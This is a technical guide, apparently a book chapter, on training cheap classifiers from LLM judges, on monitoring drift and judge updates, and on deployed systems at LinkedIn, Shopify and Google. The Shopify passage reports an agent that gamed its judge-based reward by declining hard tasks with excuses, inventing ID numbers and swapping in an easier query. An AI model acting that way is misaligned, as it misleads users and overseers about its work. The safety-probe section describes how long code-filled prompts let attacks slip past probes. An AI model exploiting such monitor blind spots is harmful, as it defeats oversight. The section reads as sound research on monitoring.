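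Training examples need weights too, because every deferred post enters the store but each kept post has only a 1% chance of entering. Each audited post therefore stands for 100 kept posts. Without weights, the five slang posts audited each day would have little effect among 10,000 deferred posts. A weight of 100 restores their real share, but it also makes a single mistaken verdict count 100 times. If the judge audits 100 slang posts a day instead, each needs a weight of only 5.

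### Judge audits and human audits

A judge audit measures only how often the cheap model disagrees with the judge, so it misses errors the two share. If the judge doesn't recognise the new insult either, it will approve all 500 posts and the audit will find no errors. Errors in confident verdicts, which are the ones a cascade keeps, may be especially likely to be shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a cheap judge's errors overlapped most with those of the judge behind it where the cheap judge was most confident.

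Moderators can't read 900 posts a day, but a smaller sample is enough to estimate the error rate. In a week, the judge audits 6,300 posts and disagrees with the student on 126. The moderators could label all 126, plus a random 350 of the posts on which the two models agree, without seeing either verdict. Suppose they find the student wrong on 85 of the 126, and both models wrong on 11 of the 350. The student's error rate is then

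2% × 85/126 + 98% × 11/350 = 1.3% + 3.1% = 4.4%

The 11 errors in 350 posts give an estimated error rate of about 3%. This is more than twice the disagreement rate, and the judge makes most of the same errors. The estimate is rough, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 2% to over 5%. Labels from several weeks would narrow this range.

### Alarms that need no labels

Other monitors use only the classifier's outputs. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest scores from four safety classifiers with their scores on normal traffic. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 messages on average. However, the normal traffic was harmless and the new traffic was mostly harmful, so the experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a large change in traffic, not a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic,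 false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. Posts containing the slang would probably not set off such an alarm, because their scores look like those of thousands of harmless posts.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead trained small models, called probes, to estimate from a classifier's internal state whether each of its verdicts was wrong. Probes given only the classifier's score caught fewer of the harmful items it had missed, because the classifier had confidently marked those items as safe.

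The team then gradually mixed new categories of harmful content into the traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but typically only once the new category reached 11.5% of the traffic, 23 times the slang's share. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 unchanged streams.

In a second experiment, each alarm led to an audit of 300 labelled items, with up to three further audits if needed. The team retrained the probes and tested the result on 300 other items. It accepted the update if the share of violations caught and the share of harmless items blocked were each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. An update passed in 79 of 100 cases. But in only 44 of those 79 did the update catch more violations than the system it replaced, so many passed because the drift had done little damage. Using as many labels as the data allowed raised the number of successes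 only to 87. The remaining cases needed a retrained classifier, not just new probes.

When the researchers introduced several categories one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a category that never triggered an alarm. Without an alarm, there was no audit to provide labels, so they couldn't confirm that the change was harmless. A daily random audit would have provided labels anyway.

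### Neural caching on a changing stream

Vlahos repeated the neural caching experiments of Ramírez and colleagues with streams that changed suddenly. In the harshest test, the cases arrived grouped by label, one label after another. The table gives online accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

| Rule for calling the judge | Stable stream | One label at a time | One label at a time, adapted loop |
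|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 73.5% | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| Front-loading | 72.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| Entropy | 72.0% | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| Random | 68.5% | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Coreset | 66.0% | 61.7% | 58.6% |

Front-loading did worst because it uses its whole budget on the first labels to arrive. Margin sampling fell from first place to fourth, probably for the same reason as with the slang: a student that has just trained on one label becomes confident in it, then makes confident mistakes when the next label arrives. Random selection, which doesn't depend on the student's confidence, rose from fourth place to first.

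For the adapted loop, Vlahos retrained the student every 500 requests instead of every 1,000 and kept only the latest 500 labels. The fixed threshold became one that followed recent scores. For margin sampling it was

threshold = average of the last 50 margins − 0.8 × their standard deviation

These changes helped margin, entropy and random selection but not the other two rules. With the moving threshold, margin and entropy left much of their budget unused until late in the stream, which may be why random selection still did best.

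Less extreme changes did much less harm. On the emotions task, margin sampling scored 65.6% on a stable stream and 56.4% when the labels came one at a time. When Vlahos shuffled a quarter of the cases back into random order, margin sampling recovered to 62.2%, while random selection scored 57.0%. The forum should therefore keep margin sampling for most calls and use random audits to find what it misses.

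Changes in wording also had smaller effects. Margin sampling scored 64.6% when messages arrived from shortest to longest and 65.7% in the opposite order. In another test, where half the messages contained typos, margin sampling scored 61.7% when these came last and 63.8% when they came first. Coreset scored 6 to 7 points lower than on clean text, probably because misspellings distort the similarity measure it uses.

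The order of the labels mattered more. Margin sampling scored 65.7% when the emotions hardest for the judge came first and 56.1% when the easiest came first. A loop that does well on easy early cases may therefore be poorly prepared for later ones.

All of these changes were simulated and sudden, so the results may not hold for gradual ones.

### Resetting the threshold

Vlahos also found that the best fixed thresholds differed between stable and changing streams, although choosing the best one usually gained only a point or two. Engineers should also check the threshold after retraining. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) notes that they have to tune confidence thresholds again on labelled data for every new pair of models or change in difficulty. If the deferral rate falls after retraining, the student may have improved or just become overconfident, so engineers should audit the posts it has stopped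 deferring before they count the savings.

Under label shift, they can correct the student's probabilities without retraining it. Suppose a campaign raises spam from 2% of posts to 10%, but spam still looks the same. Then

new odds of spam = old odds × (10/90) / (2/98)

A post with a 20% chance of being spam has odds of 0.25. The correction multiplies those odds by 5.4, which raises the probability to 58%. The engineers can estimate the new share of spam from the deferred and audited posts, using the weights described above.

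The correction wouldn't help with the slang, because the student has never learned that the word can be an insult. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) similarly concludes that, under large shifts, calibration can't make up for information a classifier failed to learn.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests setting one threshold on ordinary cases and another on deliberately shifted ones, then using the stricter of the two. This method produced the fewest violations of the error limit in its experiments, but the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. The paper also recommends reporting how many cases the model answers, since a model can avoid all errors by deferring every case.

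### When the rules or the users change

Suppose 1% of posts contain the self-promotion that the forum has just banned. About 3,000 of the 300,000 stored labels then follow the old rule. The student confidently allows these posts, and the audit picks up only ten new examples a day. Even after a month, the old labels would outnumber the new ones by ten to one. Relabelling all 3,000 would cost 300,000 units, about a quarter of a day's spending.

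The engineers need to record the version of the rules and the judge with every verdict so they can find the labels affected by a change. The moderators should update the gold set before anyone tests a new student on it, or a student that follows the new rule will look worse than one that doesn't. The judge's instructions need the same update. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it judge drift when an unchanged judge agrees less with the intended human policy because the policy or the cases have changed.

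The student's decisions may also change what people post. A spammer who sees one wording removed and another stay up will probably send more of what stayed up. If the student catches 95% of 2,000 spam posts, it misses 100. If spammers posted ten copies of each missed post the next day, the same student would miss 1,000.

Similarly, a correction for the judge's errors can stop working when the student changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that this can happen even if the prompts stay the same, because a new version of the judged system may write in a style that the judge scores differently. After retraining the note-writing student, the forum should compare the judge with its moderators again.

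### When a provider changes the judge

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the forum needs a way to notice. In Li's method, the judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled cases. Since the cases and labels stay the same, the judge must have changed if its average gap from the human labels shifts. Having the judge relabel 200 gold posts every night would cost the forum 20,000 units, under 2% of its daily spending.

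Checking the result repeatedly creates its own problem. Li found that an ordinary statistical test with a 5% significance level, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The alternative is a betting test, which starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every score by

1 + bet × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, and the size of the bet depends only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, no matter how often anyone checks. A second test with the gap's sign reversed detects changes in the other direction.

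With 200 fixed answers and one rescored for every five new answers, this method detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. With 50 fixed answers and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the switch in only 4. Too few checks can also lead engineers to blame the wrong component. When Li simulated a harsher judge, the method with the sparse schedule misattributed the change to the monitored system in 98 of 120 runs, because the quality alarm went off long before the check on the judge did.

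Updating a judge model often shifts its scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

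An average can hide more serious changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open-weight models and their successors score the same research proposals. The main change from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 was more lenient scoring. Gemma 4 was harsher than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, though its written comments were still specific to each one.

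If a new judge is only harsher or more lenient than the old one, engineers can adjust its scores. If it ranks cases differently, they have to rescore the old cases, because no formula can recover the new order from the old scores. If it hardly distinguishes between cases, they shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to tell these situations apart. The test gave a sensible diagnosis of the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 but understated its size. In the test, 12.5% of proposals moved across the cut-off, compared with 33% in the larger pool.

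Newer judges aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring models in two series and found a robust gain between only one pair.

The student may also depend on a provider's model if it classifies posts from embeddings, which are numerical summaries that another model produces. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that minimal updates to the underlying model can silently break a toxicity classifier, and recommends retraining the classifier after every update.

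### Replacing the judge and releasing a new student

The forum should prepare for a replacement while the old judge is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to one model in the middle of the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy version. A safe replacement has six steps:

1. Record the exact version of both judges and save the old one's instructions.
2. Have both judges label the gold set and a few thousand recent posts, including deferred and audited ones. Run each judge twice on some of them to measure how often it contradicts itself.
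3. Compare both judges with the moderators' labels, separately for each category. Revise the new judge's instructions if it does worse on an important one, then test it on fresh posts.
4. Relabel the training examples with the new judge, so that the student doesn't learn two standards at once. For a training sample of 20,000 posts, this costs 2 million units, less than two days' spending.
5. Train a new student, set its thresholds and run it alongside the old one without letting it act on posts.
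6. Release it if it passes the tests, and keep the old student with its thresholds.

Running each judge twice keeps engineers from mistaking noise for a real change. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, only 12 points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

The release test should compare the old and new students on the same posts. Suppose they differ on 40 of 1,000 gold posts, and the new student matches the moderators' labels on 26 of those and the old one on 14. The new student is 1.2 points more accurate, with a standard error of about √40/1,000, or 0.6 points, so the improvement could still be due to chance. The forum might release the new student anyway if it fixes a known problem and no important category gets worse.

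Small test sets make decisions about whether to accept an update unreliable. With 300 labels, Sandoval and Topcu's estimates of the share of violations caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so an update could pass or fail the 5-point tolerance by chance. *SHIFT-JEV* recommends accepting an update only if it improves results on held-out cases, and testing on more than the 80 cases it used.

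If errors rise after a release while the posts and the judge stay the same, the engineers should go back to the old student. This won't help when the posts or rules have changed, because the old student wasn't trained on the change either. A quicker fix is to send the affected posts straight to the judge. For the slang, this would cost 50,000 units a day, about 4% of the loop's spending, and would work only if the judge can detect the insult.

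### When the loop trains on its own output

Storing the student's confident labels as free extra training data would make the next student even more confident in the mistake about the slang. Each day, the student would add about 495 "allowed" labels for the slang, against five corrections from the audit.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed how damage can build up when generative models train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones, which they called model collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), such training gradually removes rare cases and reduces variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces the damage to finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training, which all add errors in every generation.

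For example, a model that learns only an average might estimate it from real measurements, then generate the same number of new measurements around its estimate. If each later model learns only from the previous model's measurements, every generation adds the same amount of sampling error, so after n generations the estimate's variance is n times what it was after the first.

If each model instead learns from all the measurements so far, generation i contributes only 1/i of its sampling error to the average. The variance is then multiplied by

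1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same contrast in 2024, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Errors kept growing when generated data replaced real data but stayed bounded when the data accumulated.

Keeping a fixed share r of real data in each generation also limits the variance in this example, to 1/(1 − (1 − r)²) times the original. That is about 5 times for 10% real data and 50 times for 1%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple model under complete replacement and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. In this example, though, the variance can still grow a lot before it reaches the limit.

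Researchers still disagree about how well mixing in real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies that find collapse even with mixed data, and others that find accumulating data only delays it. Work on generated labels is closer to the forum's situation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* describes findings that repeated training on a model's own labels loses part of the signal, and that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse.

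When a judge labels fresh posts, errors don't build up over generations of students, because people write the posts and the judge doesn't learn from the students. Each student picks up some of the judge's errors and adds its own, but the next one starts again from the judge's labels. The judge's systematic errors don't grow, but retraining the student won't remove them.

This protection disappears if the student's decisions influence the labels in some other way. Engineers might use them as examples in the judge's prompt, or moderators might see them before labelling a post. The store should therefore record whether each label came from a human, the judge or the student, and training should leave out the student's. On-policy distillation is different because the teacher supplies new corrections to the text the student writes.

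### Finding the cause

Where disagreement appears can suggest its cause. ZeroEntropy's *Distillation Drift* (2026), a guide from a company that makes small specialised models, suggests that more disagreement in a few groups points to new kinds of cases, while more disagreement everywhere points to a changed judge. This is only a first guess, because a judge can change unevenly, as Gemma 4 did when it changed in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals. Rescoring the fixed set is a better test of whether the judge has changed.

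| Sign | Likely cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Student and judge disagree more in a few groups; the judge's verdicts on the fixed set are unchanged | New kinds of posts | Audit those groups more heavily and send them to the judge until a retrained student passes |
| The judge's verdicts on the fixed set change | The provider updated the judge | Return to the old version if possible; otherwise compare by category and relabel |
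| Student and judge agree, but moderators disagree with both | The judge shares the student's mistake, or its instructions are out of date | Correct the judge and the stored labels before retraining |
| The deferral rate falls after retraining | A better student or an overconfident one | Audit the posts it no longer defers |
| One label becomes much more common, with few new errors | A real change in what people post | Correct the probabilities and check the thresholds |
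| Errors rise just after a release; posts and judge are unchanged | A faulty student or threshold | Go back to the old student and its thresholds |
| The same mistake survives several retrainings | Old verdicts or the student's own labels in the store | Check where the labels came from, then remove or relabel them |

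## Loops in use: search ranking, a query agent and safety classifiers

LinkedIn, Shopify and Google have described cheap models that they trained on a stronger model's judgments and then deployed. These systems handle far more cases than any experiment could, but many of the reported accuracy figures only compare one model with another.

### LinkedIn's search results

LinkedIn members search for jobs and people in ordinary language, such as "entry level data analyst". *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company judges whether a result fits the search. A judge follows a written policy to grade each result from 0 to 4 on separate attributes, such as job title and location, and a weighted rule combines the grades. In one example, a search for an administrative assistant job in New York returned a mail handler job whose header listed New York but whose description listed Florida.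 The judge gave the job 1 for role, 0 for location and 0 overall.

Product experts graded a few hundred results under this policy. Because the set is small, they can update it within hours of a policy change. The judge was OpenAI's o3 model, and the table shows how its agreement with the experts on people searches rose during calibration. The kappas in the table are weighted, so a grade off by one counts a quarter as much as a grade off by four.

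| Change | Judge-expert kappa |
|---|---|
| First version | 0.67 |
| Experts corrected labels that the judge had disagreed with | 0.71 |
| Clearer rule for searches by name | 0.73 |
| Clearer rule for industry, after the judge invented details | 0.75 |
| Standard grades for profiles that aren't people | 0.77 |

The first gain in agreement came from changing the experts' labels, not the judge. Many of the corrections were probably right, since the judge often found evidence that an expert had overlooked deep in a long profile. But reviewing only the disputed labels nearly always raises agreement, and it misses any mistake that the experts and the judge share. The team also measured progress on the same few hundred results that guided the changes, so agreement on new searches may be lower than 0.77.

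The judge then graded 312,000 results, and LinkedIn trained a student with 8 billion parameters on its output. The team added examples of grades 0 to 3 so that the student wouldn't learn to give high grades to almost everything. The student got better at recognising both poor results (F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.85) and good ones (0.86 to 0.91), even though rebalancing can make a student too harsh. Other changes also contributed, including a better teacher and training all the weights instead of a small add-on. All these changes together raised the student's kappa with the experts from 0.54 to 0.73.

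A verdict from the student costs 1/92 as much as one from o3. Human grading would cost at least 154 times as much as the student's grading, based on the lowest pay on a crowdwork site, and LinkedIn's experts presumably cost more.

Even this student is too slow to rank live results, so LinkedIn used its judgments to train an online model. That model started with 0.6 billion parameters, and the team then cut its size by about 40%. The table gives the kappa at each link.

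| Link | People search | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Judge and expert | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Student and expert | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Student and judge | 0.81 | not reported |
| Online model and student | 0.767 (type of search not specified) | |
| Online model and expert | not reported | not reported |

The missing last row concerns the model that decides what members see, and the other figures put only a loose limit on it. Suppose the experts, the student and the online model each give every grade equally often, and all the figures come from similar searches. With this kind of kappa, the shortfalls from 1 can at worst add up:

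1 − kappa(online model, expert) ≤ (1 − 0.767) + (1 − 0.73) = 0.50

The online model's kappa with the experts could therefore be as low as 0.50. It is probably higher, because the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.58 for the 8-billion-parameter student, whose measured kappa was 0.73.

Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe an even longer chain, in which the 8-billion-parameter student grades examples for an intermediate teacher, and that teacher then trains the small ranking model. They report a kappa of 0.77 between the student and human graders, the same figure that Le and colleagues report for o3.

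In the team's experiments, converting the five grades into target probabilities raised the small model's ranking score from 0.758 to 0.842, where 1 means the results are in the order the grades imply. For job search, the team increased the training set from 200,000 to 8 million pairs of searches and results, and found no benefit from going further. A second teacher learned from members' clicks and job applications, which gives the ranking model some information that didn't come from the judge.

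LinkedIn tested the online model in two successive A/B tests on job alerts. According to the student's grades, poor matches among the top ten results fell by 28.9% in the first test and 50.9% in the second. The number of people using LinkedIn each day rose by 0.12% in the first test and 0.13% in the second. LinkedIn adds these up to a 0.25% gain.

The poor-match figures depend on the same student that taught the online model, so they wouldn't reveal any mistake that the two models share. The user numbers are independent of the judge, but they don't measure relevance alone. Le and colleagues explain that better matches also let LinkedIn send more alerts, and extra alerts could increase visits regardless of the alerts' quality.

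The judge was useful for monitoring. During one fault in the search system, the student's grades showed a 40% rise in poor matches within a week, while the closest measure of member behaviour, the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, hardly moved. When LinkedIn replayed old searches through a candidate model, the student also detected a 16% fall in good results for company searches before any member saw those results.

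### Shopify's query agent

In 2026 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, described a loop that trains an agent to answer merchants' questions about their shops. If a merchant asks which products are nearly out of stock, the agent writes and runs a query in GraphQL, a language for requesting data, and explains the result. The agent handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

The judge's rubric covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Two product experts first grade 25 random conversations without seeing each other's scores, and rewrite the rubric if their kappa (agreement beyond chance) is as low as 0.2. A sample of 25 can expose a very unclear rubric, but it is too small to measure agreement precisely. If the experts agreed on 20 of 25 pass-or-fail verdicts, with passes and fails equally common, their kappa would be 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere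 from 0.3 to 0.9.

Shopify recommends two checks after the judge has been calibrated on the experts' scores and reasons, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion of a conversation. One is to see whether the judge would have picked the winners of past A/B tests. The other is to deliberately make one of the agent's behaviours worse and see whether the matching score falls. Shopify doesn't report the results of either check, or this judge's kappa.

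The training process then runs every day:

1. The judge scores conversations from live traffic and picks out the bad ones.
2. A panel of strong models criticises each bad conversation, and another model merges the criticisms into one instruction.
3. The software inserts the instruction before the merchant's message and replays the conversation from there.
4. The judge scores the replay. If it passes, it becomes a training example. If it fails, human annotators correct it.
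5. The student trains on all the old and new examples, including the reasoning in them. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) follows, with the judge's score as the reward.

Keeping the old examples makes the student less likely to forget what it has learned. The weakness is that the same judge selects the failures, approves the repairs, provides the reward and measures the result. If the judge accepts a query that leaves out half of a merchant's stock, the conversation never reaches the panel or the annotators, and the reward trains the student to write more such queries.

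The judge's mistakes may also make up a growing share of the new examples. Suppose the panel really fixes 400 of 1,000 bad conversations, and the judge passes 95% of the good replays and 10% of the bad ones. It passes 380 good replays and 60 bad ones, so 14% of the new examples are bad. Once the student has learned to handle the easy cases, the panel might fix only 100 of 1,000. The same judge then passes 95 good replays and 90 bad ones, so nearly half of the new examples are bad.

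Shopify's claims about the result have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Total response time 38% lower, and the first token 19% sooner | Load test at 350 requests a minute |
| 16% more requests per second on the same hardware | Measured |
| About $1 million a year instead of $27 million | Estimate based on average token costs |
| Better quality than a frontier model | No figures |

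The measured gains come from compressing the agent's instructions from about 6,000 tokens to 1,500 learned ones, so they don't show whether training on the judge's verdicts worked. The cost estimate includes only serving the model, not the daily training, the panel or the annotators, although the $26 million gap is more than enough to pay for them.

Shopify's earlier work on Sidekick, its general assistant, is a reason to want figures for quality. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 talk, reports that calibration raised the judge's agreement with humans, measured by kappa, from 0.02 to 0.61, close to the 0.69 between humans. Even so, once the judge's scores became part of the reward, the model learned to exploit that reward. It explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting hard tasks, and it made up ID numbers. When asked for customers whose account status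 was "enabled", it searched for customers with a tag containing that word.

Shopify corrected the judge and the programs that check the agent's syntax. The judge's correlation with humans rose from 0.66 to 0.75, and the accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%. After these corrections, the quality of whole conversations only matched that of a model with supervised training alone.

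Shopify trained a third agent to build automated workflows for merchants. It matched the existing agent on 300 hand-written test cases, but when Shopify gave it 1% of live traffic, merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the existing agent's. The test cases had left out common requests, such as editing an existing workflow or setting up emails.

The team built a new judge, calibrated it on hundreds of human-annotated conversations, and checked it against how often merchants activated workflows. Each week, a conversation now enters the training data only if the judge scores it highly and the merchant activated the workflow. Shopify says this loop closed the gap in two weeks. Activation is a noisy signal, because a merchant may ignore a good workflow or switch on a faulty one, but the judge's mistakes don't affect it directly.

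### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Safety monitoring needs a student that takes little compute even more than search does, since a company may want to check every conversation with its model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes as students. Instead of text, the probes take as input the activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which are numbers the model computes internally, and estimate whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, as medical or investment advice might.

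The best design on the development data computes two numbers for each token: how much evidence it gives of high stakes, and how much weight that evidence should have. The weights add up to 1, and

score = sum over tokens of weight × evidence

The software converts the score into a probability. If the model is already running to answer the user, its activations require no extra compute, and the probe uses about a millionth of the compute that a separate language model would need to read the same conversation.

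GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote and labelled about 8,000 training examples. On new examples of the same kind, the probe ranked a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one more than 99% of the time. On six datasets unlike the training data, such as medical notes and social media posts, it did so about 92% of the time, compared with 93% for Llama-3.3-70B when prompted to judge the stakes directly.

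This small difference grows at the strict thresholds a monitor might need. When the team allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes cases, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. If one real conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct. That is not accurate enough to block users automatically, but it could be good enough to choose which conversations a larger model should check.

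GPT-4o also labelled the unfamiliar datasets, so these figures mostly measure agreement with the teacher. The researchers checked about 20 cases from each dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether a case was high-stakes 86.7% of the time, and with each other 77.6% of the time. However, they had already removed the cases that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous or could not label confidently, and a monitor would still encounter such cases in use.

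Some of the probe's mistakes came from misleading words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so after the researchers deleted "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". The training data probably contributed to these mistakes, because a classifier that only counted words could label the training examples with 88.9% accuracy.

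Adding just 32 examples from the traffic that the probe will monitor improved it, and with enough of them it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) similarly concludes that the range of situations in the training data matters more than how hard the examples are.

Even with correct training labels, a classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using attack prompts labelled by human security experts. A probe of the same general type as McKenzie and colleagues' missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of code.

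Averaging over tokens can explain this. Suppose each token of a 50-token request gives evidence of +4, each token of the harmless text around it gives −1, and the probe gives each request token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 1,000-token text, the request gets 84% of the total weight and the overall score is +3.2. In a 100,000-token text, the request gets 5% and the score is −0.8, so the probe misses it.

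Training on long texts reduced the misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. A cheaper fix was to average the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. With this change, the probe missed 3% of the long attacks after training only on short texts. It also raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, up from none with the original, because a longer text has more windows that could set off an alarm by chance. Google has since used this research to deploy probes in Gemini.

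### Small safety classifiers and Google's ad filter

A student can also be an ordinary text classifier, which doesn't need access to another model's activations. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts. One of their students classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, where large safety models take seconds.

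The team tested the students on 6,361 prompts whose labels didn't come from the teacher. The students matched the teacher on adversarial prompts but did worse on a cleaner set. The smallest text-generating student falsely flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher. The test had 600 harmless prompts, so the difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The teacher was the best of the candidates the team compared, but its average F1 across the categories of harm was only 0.52, so matching it is a modest achievement.

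Google runs a similar student on about 100 billion pairs of searches and advertisements a day. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, explain that an advertisement can be harmless alone but offensive next to a particular search, such as one for a child's graduation dress. Such cases are rare, so the team started from advertisements that people had labelled as offensive and looked for others with similar images or landing pages. A Gemini model trained on human labels then labelled billions of pairs, and the student learned only from the Gemini model's labels.

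On a test set labelled by people, the student more than doubled the previous classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare categories. The previous classifier had trained directly on human labels, so this is good evidence that a student can benefit from learning from a teacher's labels instead. However, Google doesn't publish the two values, and the student's new design may explain part of the gain.

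In a live test, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without increasing false alarms. A larger Gemini model judged the results. When it disagreed with human experts on difficult cases, a panel sided with the model more often than with the experts. Google gave the judge a different design from the teacher's to reduce the errors they share, although both come from the Gemini family.

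Google monitors the deployed student by tracking its average score and having the teacher label samples of live traffic. Neither check catches mistakes that the student and teacher share. The team says the human-labelled sets need continual updates because ideas of what is offensive keep changing.

### Where people and outcomes enter

| System | Evidence from people or events | How often | Claims that rest on a model's verdicts |
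|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn search | Expert grades for the judge and the 8-billion-parameter student; numbers of daily users; clicks and applications in training | Grades after policy changes; user numbers in each A/B test | The online model's accuracy; fewer poor matches |
| Shopify's query agent | Expert scores; annotators' corrections | Scores at calibration; corrections as daily repairs fail | Better quality than a frontier model; no loss from shorter instructions |
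| High-stakes probes | The researchers' labels on about 120 test cases | Once | Nearly all the accuracy figures |
| Google's ad filter | Human labels for training the teacher and testing the student | Continual updates, with no stated schedule | More than 80% fewer offensive pairs |

Shopify's query agent gets human corrections most often, but annotators only see conversations that the judge has rejected twice. Their corrections can improve the student on failures the judge detects, but can't reveal what the judge wrongly accepts. Google's human-labelled test is run less often but can catch mistakes that the teacher and student share.

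The missing checks would take little work compared with building the systems. LinkedIn could run its online model on the few hundred results that its experts have already graded. Shopify could have its annotators read 300 random conversations that the judge had passed. If they found nothing wrong, the share of bad conversations among all those the judge passes would very probably be below 1%.
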